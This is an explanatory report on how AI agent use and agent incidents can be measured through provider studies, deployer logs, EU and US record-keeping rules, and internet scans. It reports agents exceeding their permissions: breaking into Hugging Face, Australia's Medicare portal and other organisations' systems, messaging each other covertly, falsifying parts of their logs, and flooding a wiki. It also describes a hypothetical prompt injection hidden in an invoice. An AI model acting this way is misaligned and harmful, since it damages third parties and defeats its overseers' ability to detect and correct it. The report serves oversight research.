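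Anthropic can see more of how agents work in Claude Code, because it makes the product and can follow a whole session. The company measured how long Claude worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

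These results come from interactive sessions, in which someone has Claude Code open. They exclude runs that a script starts with nobody present, so the findings on human oversight apply only to sessions where a person was there. A later Anthropic report also used interactive sessions, about 400,000 of them from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of API tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. The pattern matches Claude Code's, but Anthropic could not see how experienced its API customers were or whether someone checked the work later.

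### Codex, Perplexity and evidence from outside the providers

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. All six researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors with university posts. They used automated classifiers, as the chat studies do, to compare people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI staff.

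The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. In a 28-day period, fewer than 1% of active personal users used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the group's output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. Among business users, 17.3% used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of their output tokens. Among OpenAI's staff, it produced 99.8%.

More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Since January, the share of personal users who had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours had risen nearly tenfold. Someone running three long jobs at once can't follow every step of each, so users themselves may not know in detail what their agents did.

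Codex use is also an imperfect measure of agent use. External tools were involved in 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, so some agent work happens inside the chat app. The three groups that Johnston and colleagues studied also exclude agents that companies build themselves on OpenAI's API.

Yang and colleagues have studied Perplexity's agents twice. Their 2025 study found that people used a browser agent for many things, including work, study, shopping and travel. Their 2026 study compared Perplexity's ordinary search with its more independent Computer product on matched tasks. Computer did much more of the work and finished sooner, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. Both studies cover only Perplexity's customers, so they provide little evidence about people who use other companies' agents, or agents that their makers don't monitor.

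Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2025 about agents in production and, according to Anthropic's summary, found that the agents tended to be simple and supervised by people. The survey predates most of the growth in agent traffic.

Outsiders can also look for agent use in public code on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. A project may count the same whether an agent changed one line or wrote all of it. Outsiders cannot inspect private projects, where most companies keep their code, and an agent's work is hard to spot if nothing in the project's history names the agent.

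*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools that developers built for agents using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The catalogue shows what agents could do on any provider's model, but it leaves out companies' private tools, and a tool's existence doesn't prove that an agent uses it. The researchers present the method as a complement to studies of logs, which they say come mostly from American platforms.

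### Three incidents that tested detection

None of these studies measures how quickly anyone notices when an agent does something it should not, but three incidents in 2026 give some evidence. In each, the developer was running its own agents in its own tests and kept logs, so these agents should have been among the easiest to watch.

#### Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of the incident to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents, which it was not supposed to be able to contact. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the affected system. The people handling it did not know what the messages meant, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

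Agents in those tests were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. The company disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note.

The alert on 19 July was about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had turned to after attacking Hugging Face. If they had stopped after that first attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find it.

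According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They had more of the record than outsiders usually see, with more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. They concluded that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

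Three people worked on the analysis for six days. To read every transcript, each of them would have had to get through about 72 very long ones a day, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the relevant activity, and in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record on a small scale. Even a company that keeps every log therefore cannot assume that a log is a complete and accurate account of what an agent did.

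METR did not examine the May events, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems or OpenAI's handling of the incident. The dates for these come from OpenAI's account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR states that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report.

#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved aggregate health statistics and internal file names, some of them not public. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records.

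TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion to 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents, says OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The dates probably differ only because of time zones. The team found the intrusion while reviewing what OpenAI called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began this review after the Hugging Face attack.

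OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. It said it had spent the month since discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed the notice to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, and the prime minister then announced it.

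Services Australia seems to have learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI's email. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence. On 23 November, at a senator's request, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, making them public. These messages show when officials knew of the intrusion, but they do not replace the agent's own log, which outside researchers have not examined the way METR examined the log in the Hugging Face case.

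#### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

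Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but nobody traced it to Anthropic at the time. Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had not known they were connected to the internet either.

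Staff at Anthropic and Irregular worked through the transcripts together. Anthropic was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all of them, and promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Attack from 11 July; first warning sign 12 May | 18 June | From April |
| Developer identified it | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 11 or 12 August | 23–24 July |
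| Days from event to identification | 9 | About 54 | At least 84 for the earliest |
| Developer told those affected | By 21 July | 10 September | 27 July, except one organisation it had not reached |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Australian government, at least nine days after OpenAI's email | 30 July |
| Who read the agents' logs | OpenAI and its advisers; METR's team | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular |

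### Logs that nobody had read

The delays occurred even though the data existed. In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, the evidence was already in the company's records, and staff found it after another incident gave them a reason to look. Anthropic found its cases within a day of starting its search, and it acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time or reviewing them more thoroughly would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In the Hugging Face case, someone had seen part of the evidence in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not learn of its significance.

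How quickly a finding is disclosed also depends on the company. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia what it had found, while Anthropic took three days to tell the affected organisations. The Australian case involved a government and a vulnerability that had to be confirmed, but Anthropic's involved intrusions into production systems and was not much simpler.

Outsiders can sometimes find an incident before the company discloses it. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI agents had left on a disused German wiki for software developers. The site had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's public edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment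 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Few sites are so quiet or publish every change. On a busy commercial site, the same posts could easily have passed for spam.

### What this means for customers' agents

The rate of these incidents does not apply to customers' use. An agent that checks invoices, for example, is far less likely to attack a system. Claude broke into real systems in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, but it had been asked to attack something and was running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model, also running with reduced safeguards.

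A developer's tests would probably also miss some problems among customers, who run far more agents on more varied work and often give them real passwords and access to live systems. A firm running an open-weight model has no provider's classifier screening its use. The three incidents don't show whether customers' agents misbehave once in a million runs or once in a billion.

METR had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without a total number of runs, this count of known cases doesn't give a rate.

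The detection delays are more informative because they can be compared with how long providers keep API text. Suppose a customer's agent had entered the Medicare portal on 18 June through an API with the usual 30-day retention limit. Unless a classifier had flagged the run, the provider would have deleted the text by about 18 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI found the actual intrusion. Under the same limit, text from Anthropic's earliest cases would have been deleted at least seven weeks before Anthropic looked. Only text from the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI identified within nine days, would still have been available. Under ZDR, the provider would have had no text to check in any of the three cases.

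A longer retention period would help only if the provider could reconstruct the agent's run, and in February Anthropic could not reliably do this for API customers. The best remaining evidence would probably be the customer's own trace, if the customer kept one and someone had a reason to read it. A building firm, for example, is unlikely to review months of invoice checks because of a news story about Hugging Face.

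Monitoring has improved since the summer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external settings, including every internal use that involves tools, such as its own staff's agents. It does not list the external settings that remain unmonitored. A monitor can also catch a bad action in progress only if it sees enough of the run to recognise it.

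Public reports are also likely to overrepresent the developers. When a famous company's agent breaks into a government site, journalists write about it and parliament asks for the emails. If the building firm's invoice agent got into a supplier's accounts, the firm might apologise to the supplier and tell nobody else. A criminal who sent an agent there on purpose would have good reason to keep quiet.

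## Logs held by the organisations that deploy AI

Providers usually delete the text of API requests within a month or two, after which the deployer's own records may be the only ones left. Deployers keep these records to trace faults, bill customers and satisfy auditors. Hardly any publish anything from them, and outsiders have little legal right to see them.

### What a deployer holds

The simplest record is an application log. The maker of the contract-checking website might log that user 318 uploaded a file at 10:42 and that the model replied in six seconds. Programmers write these logs mainly to find faults, so they may not include the prompt.

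Enterprise workspaces provide audit exports, such as the time-stamped conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise. An export is good evidence of AI use in one workspace, but it leaves out employees' personal accounts, AI websites that other departments subscribe to, and programs that call a model through an API. A company that wants to see all of its AI use has to join records from several vendors, which may identify the same employee in different ways.

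Security software on staff laptops might raise an alert when somebody pastes client account numbers into a chat site. The alert may contain little more than a time, an account, a rule and a severity. The analyst who closes it adds more useful information by noting whether it was a false alarm. Under schemes such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic depends on customers to send back this kind of verdict.

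For agents, the fullest record is the trace.

### One agent run, field by field

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends that format to agents. The format's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, recognises operations such as starting an agent, calling a model, running a tool and searching for documents. It also requires a conversation identifier, which links all the spans from one run. Anthropic had no such link when it studied its API customers' agents, so it had to analyse individual tool calls instead.

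The table shows what the building firm's trace might contain if its agent checked one timber invoice. Recording the text is optional, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, an online course for developers.

| Step | Saved without the text | Added if the developer turns on text capture |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts | Agent's name, conversation identifier, time | Standing instructions |
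| Model call | Model, provider, token counts, duration | Prompt, and the model's request to open the invoice |
| Tool opens a file | Tool's name, duration, any error | File name and the invoice itself |
| Search of the contract store | Store's name, duration | Query and the clauses it returned |
| Model call | Model, token counts, cached tokens, duration | Model's conclusion that the price is 4% too high |
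| Tool sends an email | Tool's name, duration, any error | Recipient and message |
| Agent ends | Total duration | Final report to the clerk |

If the supplier had hidden a line of white text in the invoice telling the agent to email the supplier the firm's contract with a rival, a trace without text capture would contain an email step that looks like the one on any other night. An investigator would need the optional text fields to find the hidden line, the recipient and the attachment. The course also mentions a recommendation to store the text separately and put only a reference to it in the trace, which would let a firm show an auditor the sequence of steps without opening its contracts.

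The format is still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the part that covers model calls, still had the status "Development" in April 2026. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, version 1.40 added document searches and cached tokens, and version 1.41 added the tokens a model uses for reasoning. Earlier, the format recorded each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced many entries that were hard to search. Traces that two firms made a year apart may therefore have different fields, and anyone pooling them would have to convert them first.

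A trace also covers only the steps that the developer's software reports. If the agent writes a script that contacts ten websites, the trace may record only one tool call. Agents can tamper with records, as METR found in some of the Hugging Face transcripts.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties to keep such records only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that rank job applicants, score people's credit or grade exams, and safety components in products such as lifts. An agent that checks invoices is not among them, so the Act does not require the building firm to log its agent's work.

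The Act uses "provider" for the company that puts an AI system on the market, such as the maker of a recruitment tool. This system provider is often not the company that runs the underlying model. Under Article 25, the building firm could become a system provider itself if it made a general chatbot high-risk by changing its purpose, for example by having it rank applicants.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties in the table come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, and from the European Commission's *Article 12*.

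| Duty | Article | Who must do it | Applies from | Who receives or may see the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging | 12 | System provider | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Whoever controls the logs |
| Keep logs for at least six months | 19 and 26(6) | System provider and deployer, each for logs it controls | Same | National authorities, on a reasoned request to the system provider; deployers must cooperate with them |
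| Monitor the system in use and report risks | 26(5) | Deployer | Same | System provider or distributor, and the national authority |
| Collect and analyse data on performance after sale | 72 | System provider | 2 August 2026 | System provider; the monitoring plan is in the file it keeps for authorities |
| Report serious incidents | 73 | System provider | 2 August 2026 | National authority, which notifies the Commission |

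Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to capture events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, but it does not mention prompts or responses. The Act gives a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The maker of a recruitment tool could therefore argue that logging times, scores and errors is enough.

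The Omnibus postponed the logging duties but not the duties in Articles 72 and 73, so the duty to report incidents starts at least 16 months before the duty to keep the logs that would reveal them. For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus brought both articles forward to 2 August 2026, according to *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law. It is unclear how much this achieves, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to systems already on sale only if their design changes significantly after the later dates. A company could argue on either ground that it has nothing to report yet. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan.

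Reporting deadlines run from the day the system provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 15 days, or ten if someone has died and two for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If nobody reads the logs, the deadline may never start to run. OpenAI took about 54 days to find its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, and none of those days would have counted under this rule.

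Incident reports also go to different regulators. A company that makes both the model and the high-risk system usually reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's API reports to a national authority. Banks and insurers already report major computer failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, so their duty is narrower. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, they must file an extra report about an AI system only when fundamental rights are at stake, as with discriminatory loan decisions.

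The authorities must treat what they receive as confidential. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the authorities. A rejected job applicant can use European data protection law to request her personal data from the employer. Neither Article 21, which covers access to logs, nor Article 73 gives researchers a right of access.

### American state and sector rules

In the United States, record-keeping duties depend on the industry or the type of decision. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The state's Civil Rights Department can ask for the data when it investigates a complaint, and an applicant who sues can seek it through the court. This gives people far more time to investigate whether a hiring model discriminated than the EU's six-month minimum does.

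Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires securities brokers to keep business communications for at least three years, and the commission and the industry's own regulator can inspect them. The rule very likely covers a chatbot's messages to clients, but it is less clear whether it covers an employee's private question to a model while preparing advice. The security rules of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, require hospitals to be able to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and the health department can demand those records. A hospital can meet this requirement with an access log that shows that a doctor opened a patient's file but not what she then asked a model about it.

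California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report AI incidents. A logistics company whose agent deletes a customer's orders would not have to report it under this law.

These rules preserve evidence about identifiable decisions and patients, but they were not designed to measure AI use. None gives researchers access to the logs without the holder's consent or a court order.

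### A company that published its own figures

TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, is one of the few deployers that have published monitoring data. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that the company's British business built for staff to use inside Microsoft Teams. Sidekick searches the company's documents and program code for passages that resemble the question, then has a language model write an answer from them. It saves every question and response. Three of the six researchers worked for the company, one of them jointly with Manchester Metropolitan University.

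The published usage data run from March to June 2025. The paper reports more than 500 prompts in the first two months and 250 in the next two, but doesn't make clear whether these are totals or monthly figures. Lead users sent between 46 and 253 queries each, while occasional users averaged fewer than 20. If the figures are totals, staff sent a little over 750 prompts, and one person may have sent about a third of them. If they are monthly, that person's share was about a sixth. Either way, a few heavy users could shift the study's averages.

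Most questions drew on the company's internal documents. The next most common type needed no company data, followed by questions about program code and the software team's project records. These labels show which source Sidekick searched, so they reveal little about what the employee wanted. Conversations rarely averaged more than five questions, and on some dates the average wait for an answer rose to 46 seconds.

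The researchers also interviewed 24 members of the IT department in March and April. Sixteen praised Sidekick for finding documents, and 13 said it lacked technical detail. Eight raised concerns, including job security, distrust of AI tools and the possible disclosure of clients' information. They interviewed nobody outside IT, although the active users included people in commercial, operations and defence work.

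The paper contains no count of misuse, leaked data or harmful answers. The company may not have had such a count in those months, since it described channels for reporting safety problems as a later step, but it did have the text of every exchange. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that a deployer can publish breakdowns by job and question type without exposing that text, but their figures cover one small assistant in its first months.

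AI companies have published some figures on how their own staff use AI, such as OpenAI's figures on Codex. These employees build the products they use, so they are even less typical of workers in general than a logistics company's IT department.

### Why deployers keep their logs to themselves

Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the text of prompts, and sometimes the metadata too, since a tool name such as "draft redundancy letters" would reveal a company's plans. But a quarterly total of flagged runs reveals almost nothing about the business, so confidentiality alone cannot explain why companies don't publish such totals.

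Liability gives firms a stronger reason not to share their logs. Courts can already order disclosure, but a claimant's lawyer first has to know what to ask for, and a list of mistakes made by a firm's agents, or even a bare count, would help with that. Reporting under the AI Act has the same drawback, since the firm must notify authorities that can also enforce the law against it. Leaving out the firm's name reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a large or unusual incident may be enough to identify the firm.

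Employees also have reason to want the logs kept private. Their prompts may mention an illness or a plan to leave, and the TVS system can break down use by individual. European data protection law restricts the reuse of such records but does not cover truly anonymous statistics. In a small firm, a figure for one department may describe one person. Combining figures from many firms and leaving out groups with only a few people would remove most of the risk of identifying someone.

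Storage costs are too low to explain why a firm would not keep full logs. Saving every request from the 40-step programming job, which sent a model 1.18 million tokens in total, would take roughly 4.7 megabytes at about four characters a token. A firm that ran 1,000 such jobs a day would accumulate about 860 gigabytes in six months, which would cost around $20 a month to store at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte. Searchable monitoring software costs more, but the main expense is the time people spend reading the logs. If checking one run takes ten minutes, checking all 1,000 would take 167 hours every day, while checking a random sample of 300 runs a quarter would take about 50 hours in total.

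A firm willing to share its logs would also struggle to find anyone to give them to. Regulators take reports of serious incidents, not routine figures, and the model's provider is a supplier with its own commercial interests. In October 2024 MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, launched a scheme for organisations to share anonymised reports of AI incidents. It focuses on security, and organisations can report only the incidents they know about. No public body collects the totals needed to work out how often incidents happen, such as how many agent runs a firm had in a year.

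Of these reasons, liability and the missing recipient are the hardest for a single firm to overcome.

### How aviation and banking pool their records

American aviation has dealt with both problems. Pilots, cabin crew and air traffic controllers can report safety incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it unless it involves a crime or accident, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

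Several features of NASA's aviation incident reporting system would suit AI incidents, especially a recipient that cannot issue fines and some benefit for the person who reports. But a pilot usually notices a near miss, whereas nobody at the building firm may notice a misdirected email. NASA also warns that voluntary reports cannot give an incident rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

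A separate aviation scheme is a closer match for agent traces. Many airlines analyse flight-recorder data from routine flights and contribute it to a pool that the FAA set up in 2007 and MITRE operates. An airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing a rival's flights. Because the recorder runs whether or not anything goes wrong, analysts can calculate how often a problem occurs.

This works partly because aircraft are alike, so the same test, such as whether an approach to a runway exceeded a set rate of descent, can apply to many flights. Agents do very different jobs, so firms would first have to agree on definitions, such as "the agent sent data to an address its owner had not approved". OpenTelemetry provides common names for the steps an agent takes but no common test for whether a step was wrong.

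Since 1999, banks have shared a different kind of record through a membership body called FS-ISAC. They exchange details of cyberattacks, such as hostile network addresses and the wording of phishing emails. Article 45 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act expressly allows financial firms to do this. A bank that shares an attacker's address warns the others and admits little about itself, because the attacker is an outsider. In the same way, the building firm could tell other firms that use the supplier about a hidden instruction in an invoice. This reasoning would not apply to fraud by the firm's own staff or to its agent's mistakes.

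Neither industry learns much from members who mean harm. A fraudster running his own agents has no reason to join a pool, so even a generous scheme would measure accidents and attacks on honest firms far better than deliberate misuse.

### What deployers could share without the text

Counts of flagged events are the cheapest option, but only if the firm says how many runs it had and how many flags its staff confirmed. Suppose a firm had 200,000 runs in a quarter, its software flagged 400, and staff checked 100 of those at random and found five real problems. The estimate is then

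400 × 5 ÷ 100 = 20 real problems, or one in 10,000 runs

With so few confirmed cases, the true number among the flagged runs could reasonably lie anywhere between about 7 and 45. That range excludes any problems the software missed. If staff also checked 500 random unflagged runs and found nothing, the highest plausible rate among unflagged runs would be 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, by a standard rule of thumb. At that rate, the 199,600 unflagged runs could contain nearly 1,200 missed problems, about 60 times the headline estimate.

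Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would require checking 30,000 unflagged runs and finding nothing. Hardly any firm would do this alone, but 100 firms could do it by checking 300 runs each. The combined figure would be an average across those firms, so it could mask one badly run agent.

Incident summaries would help show how long problems go unnoticed. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on a reporting form for Article 73. The form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the dates when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company realised it had to report it. Authorities could publish the typical gaps between these dates without naming any company, but Article 73 does not require them to. California's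 SB 53 requires a state office to publish anonymised, aggregated information about developers' incidents each year from 2027.

An independent auditor could read the logs under a duty of confidence and publish only the statistics. New York City already uses a version of this for automated hiring tools: employers that use them must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must post a summary of the results. An auditor of agent logs could check that the firm counted all its runs, chose its sample at random and did not relabel awkward cases as false alarms. But the firm would be paying the auditor, who could examine only the logs the firm had kept. The audited figures would not include staff use of personal accounts or of models on their own laptops.

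## Internet scans, decoy servers and planted prompts

Security researchers can study AI use without access to anyone else's logs. They scan the internet for servers that run AI models, set up decoy servers and record who uses them, and plant traceable secrets in prompts to see who reads them.

### How a scanner finds a self-hosted model

Every computer directly on the internet has a numeric address with 65,535 numbered ports where programs can wait for requests. A scanner tries one address after another and compares any reply with those of known software. Ollama, which the building firm's clerk used to run a model on the office computer, normally waits on port 11434 and will list its installed models for anyone who can reach it.

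Internet scans cannot detect Ollama on its default settings, because it accepts requests only at 127.0.0.1, an address that every computer reserves for messages to itself. A scanner can detect the server only if its owner has changed that setting and no router or firewall blocks the connection. A server that a firm has opened only to its office network also goes undetected. Scans therefore find servers that their owners exposed to the internet, by mistake or on purpose, and miss those kept private.

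### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to look for exposed Ollama servers over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. A host is a machine as it appears in the scans, and an observation is one sighting of it. A minority of hosts accounted for most of the observations. The middle row and the host counts in this table are calculated from SentinelLABS's percentages.

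| How often the scans saw a host | Share of hosts | Number of hosts | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times | 13% | about 23,000 | about 76% |
| 2 to 100 times | 51% | about 89,000 | about 23% |
| Once | 36% | about 63,000 | under 1% |

SentinelLABS also describes a group of 5,000 hosts that were reachable 87% of the time and ran an average of 1.8 models. These look like working services with regular users. Many of the hosts seen once may have been brief experiments.

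The hosts' owners are hard to identify. One classification put 56% of hosts on the networks of fixed-line telecom companies, which include home internet providers. Another put 32% on home and telecom networks and 32% on the networks of the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type for 19% of hosts. Even when it could, it learned only which company supplied the connection, so a hospital's server and a student's could look the same.

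### Why the counts differ

In *Ollama Drama* (2025), Censys reported finding Ollama on 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025, about an eighth of the SentinelLABS total.

Most of the gap comes from counting over different periods. A host that appeared only for an hour in spring adds one to the 293-day total but almost certainly nothing to a count made on a single day in September. The 7.23 million observations average about 24,700 a day. A scan can see the same host several times in a day, so the average number of different hosts seen daily was at most 24,700. The two studies therefore roughly agree on how many servers are exposed at any one time.

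Changing addresses also inflate the longer count. Scanners normally identify a host by its address, and many home internet providers give customers a new address from time to time. A computer whose address changed every week would appear as 42 hosts over 293 days.

Censys then removed suspected decoys. More than half of the 21,100 hosts were on one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of those offered 49 or more services. No host at Hetzner, a hosting company, offered more than 26. Few real users run 49 public services on one machine, so Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were decoys, possibly set up by Amazon itself to study attackers. It excluded every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

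SentinelLABS describes no such filter. Decoys usually run all the time, so any that remained in its data would have inflated the frequently seen group by a larger percentage than the total.

Finally, Censys tested whether the remaining servers worked by asking each one what its purpose was and what its prompt was. About 1,500 answered at least one question. Censys could not tell how many of the others had timed out.

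| Count | Hosts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS, 293 days | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| SentinelLABS, seen more than 100 times | about 23,000 | Hosts that stayed reachable, perhaps including decoys |
| SentinelLABS, average day | at most 24,700 | Observations divided by days |
| Censys, one day | 21,100 | Every host found that day |
| Censys, suspected decoys removed | about 10,600 | Servers that probably belonged to real users |
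| Censys, answered a question | about 1,500 | Servers a stranger could demonstrably use |

The last row gives the best estimate of how many servers were open to abuse that day, although it is probably low. None of the rows shows how many people run models themselves. The 10,600 exposed servers would imply about a million Ollama users if one user in 100 exposes a server by mistake, and more than 10 million if one in 1,000 does. No study has measured that rate.

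### What a scan shows about use

A scan can show which models are installed. SentinelLABS found that the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families ranked first, second and third whether it counted observations, hosts or days. About 72% of the model files were in compressed 4-bit formats. In the Censys data, 87% of running models took up less than 10 gigabytes.

The most common answer to Censys's question about the prompt, given by 9% of the servers that replied, identified the model as DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek is not among SentinelLABS's top three families, probably because DeepSeek built its small R1 models on Llama and Qwen, and software may list them under those names. SentinelLABS also found that the average host listed three models in March and four by the end of the year, but a scanner can't tell which of them the owner uses most.

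These scans probably understate how large self-hosted models are, because a company that can afford to run a very large model on its own servers usually has staff who keep it off the public internet.

SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised tool use, meaning that the server reported support for it, and interprets this as a sign that the hosts are connected to other software. But a model that supports tools can use one only if the owner has written or installed a program that offers it a tool. A server might therefore advertise tool use without ever having opened a file or sent an email for its owner. The 48% is better read as an upper limit on the share of these servers that run agents.

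SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" instructions that tell the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could count only instructions the servers revealed. The count would also miss models that someone had retrained to stop refusing, since those don't need such instructions. It doesn't show how many owners meant harm, since hobbyists also use uncensored models for fiction.

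The servers' answers to Censys's questions reveal a little more about purpose. One server returned a Bible verse in Portuguese, which suggests that its owner had built a religious chatbot, and answers from numerous others described a mental health helper. The answers reflect how owners set up their servers, not what users later typed. They are also not always reliable, since one identified the model as ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not release for others to run. Asking more questions would mean using more of a stranger's computer without permission.

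Some exposed software reveals more than Ollama does. The Hacker News (2026) reported a scan that found over 90 open installations of platforms for building chatbots and agents, in government, marketing, finance and other sectors. The chatbots, their workflows and their prompts were all exposed. On one of them, the tools included functions for writing files and running code. Such installations show in detail what their owners designed an agent to do, which a count of models cannot. But these 90 organisations do not represent the many more that secured their installations.

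### Decoy servers

SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use exposed servers to write spam and phishing emails while the owners pay for the electricity, but its scans could not show whether anyone does this. Censys mentions individual cases of misuse. The owner of an exposed server may have no log of what strangers asked.

A decoy server imitates a real one and saves everything visitors do, including the text of their requests, which a scanner cannot capture. Because the decoy has no legitimate users, its operator can usually assume that a visitor is either malicious or doing research.

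Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put deliberately weak decoy relays on 20 domain names and 20 internet addresses. A relay passes requests on to an AI provider, as a gateway does. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, or about 270 per address. A few persistent programs can make a very large number of attempts, so the total doesn't show how many attackers there were.

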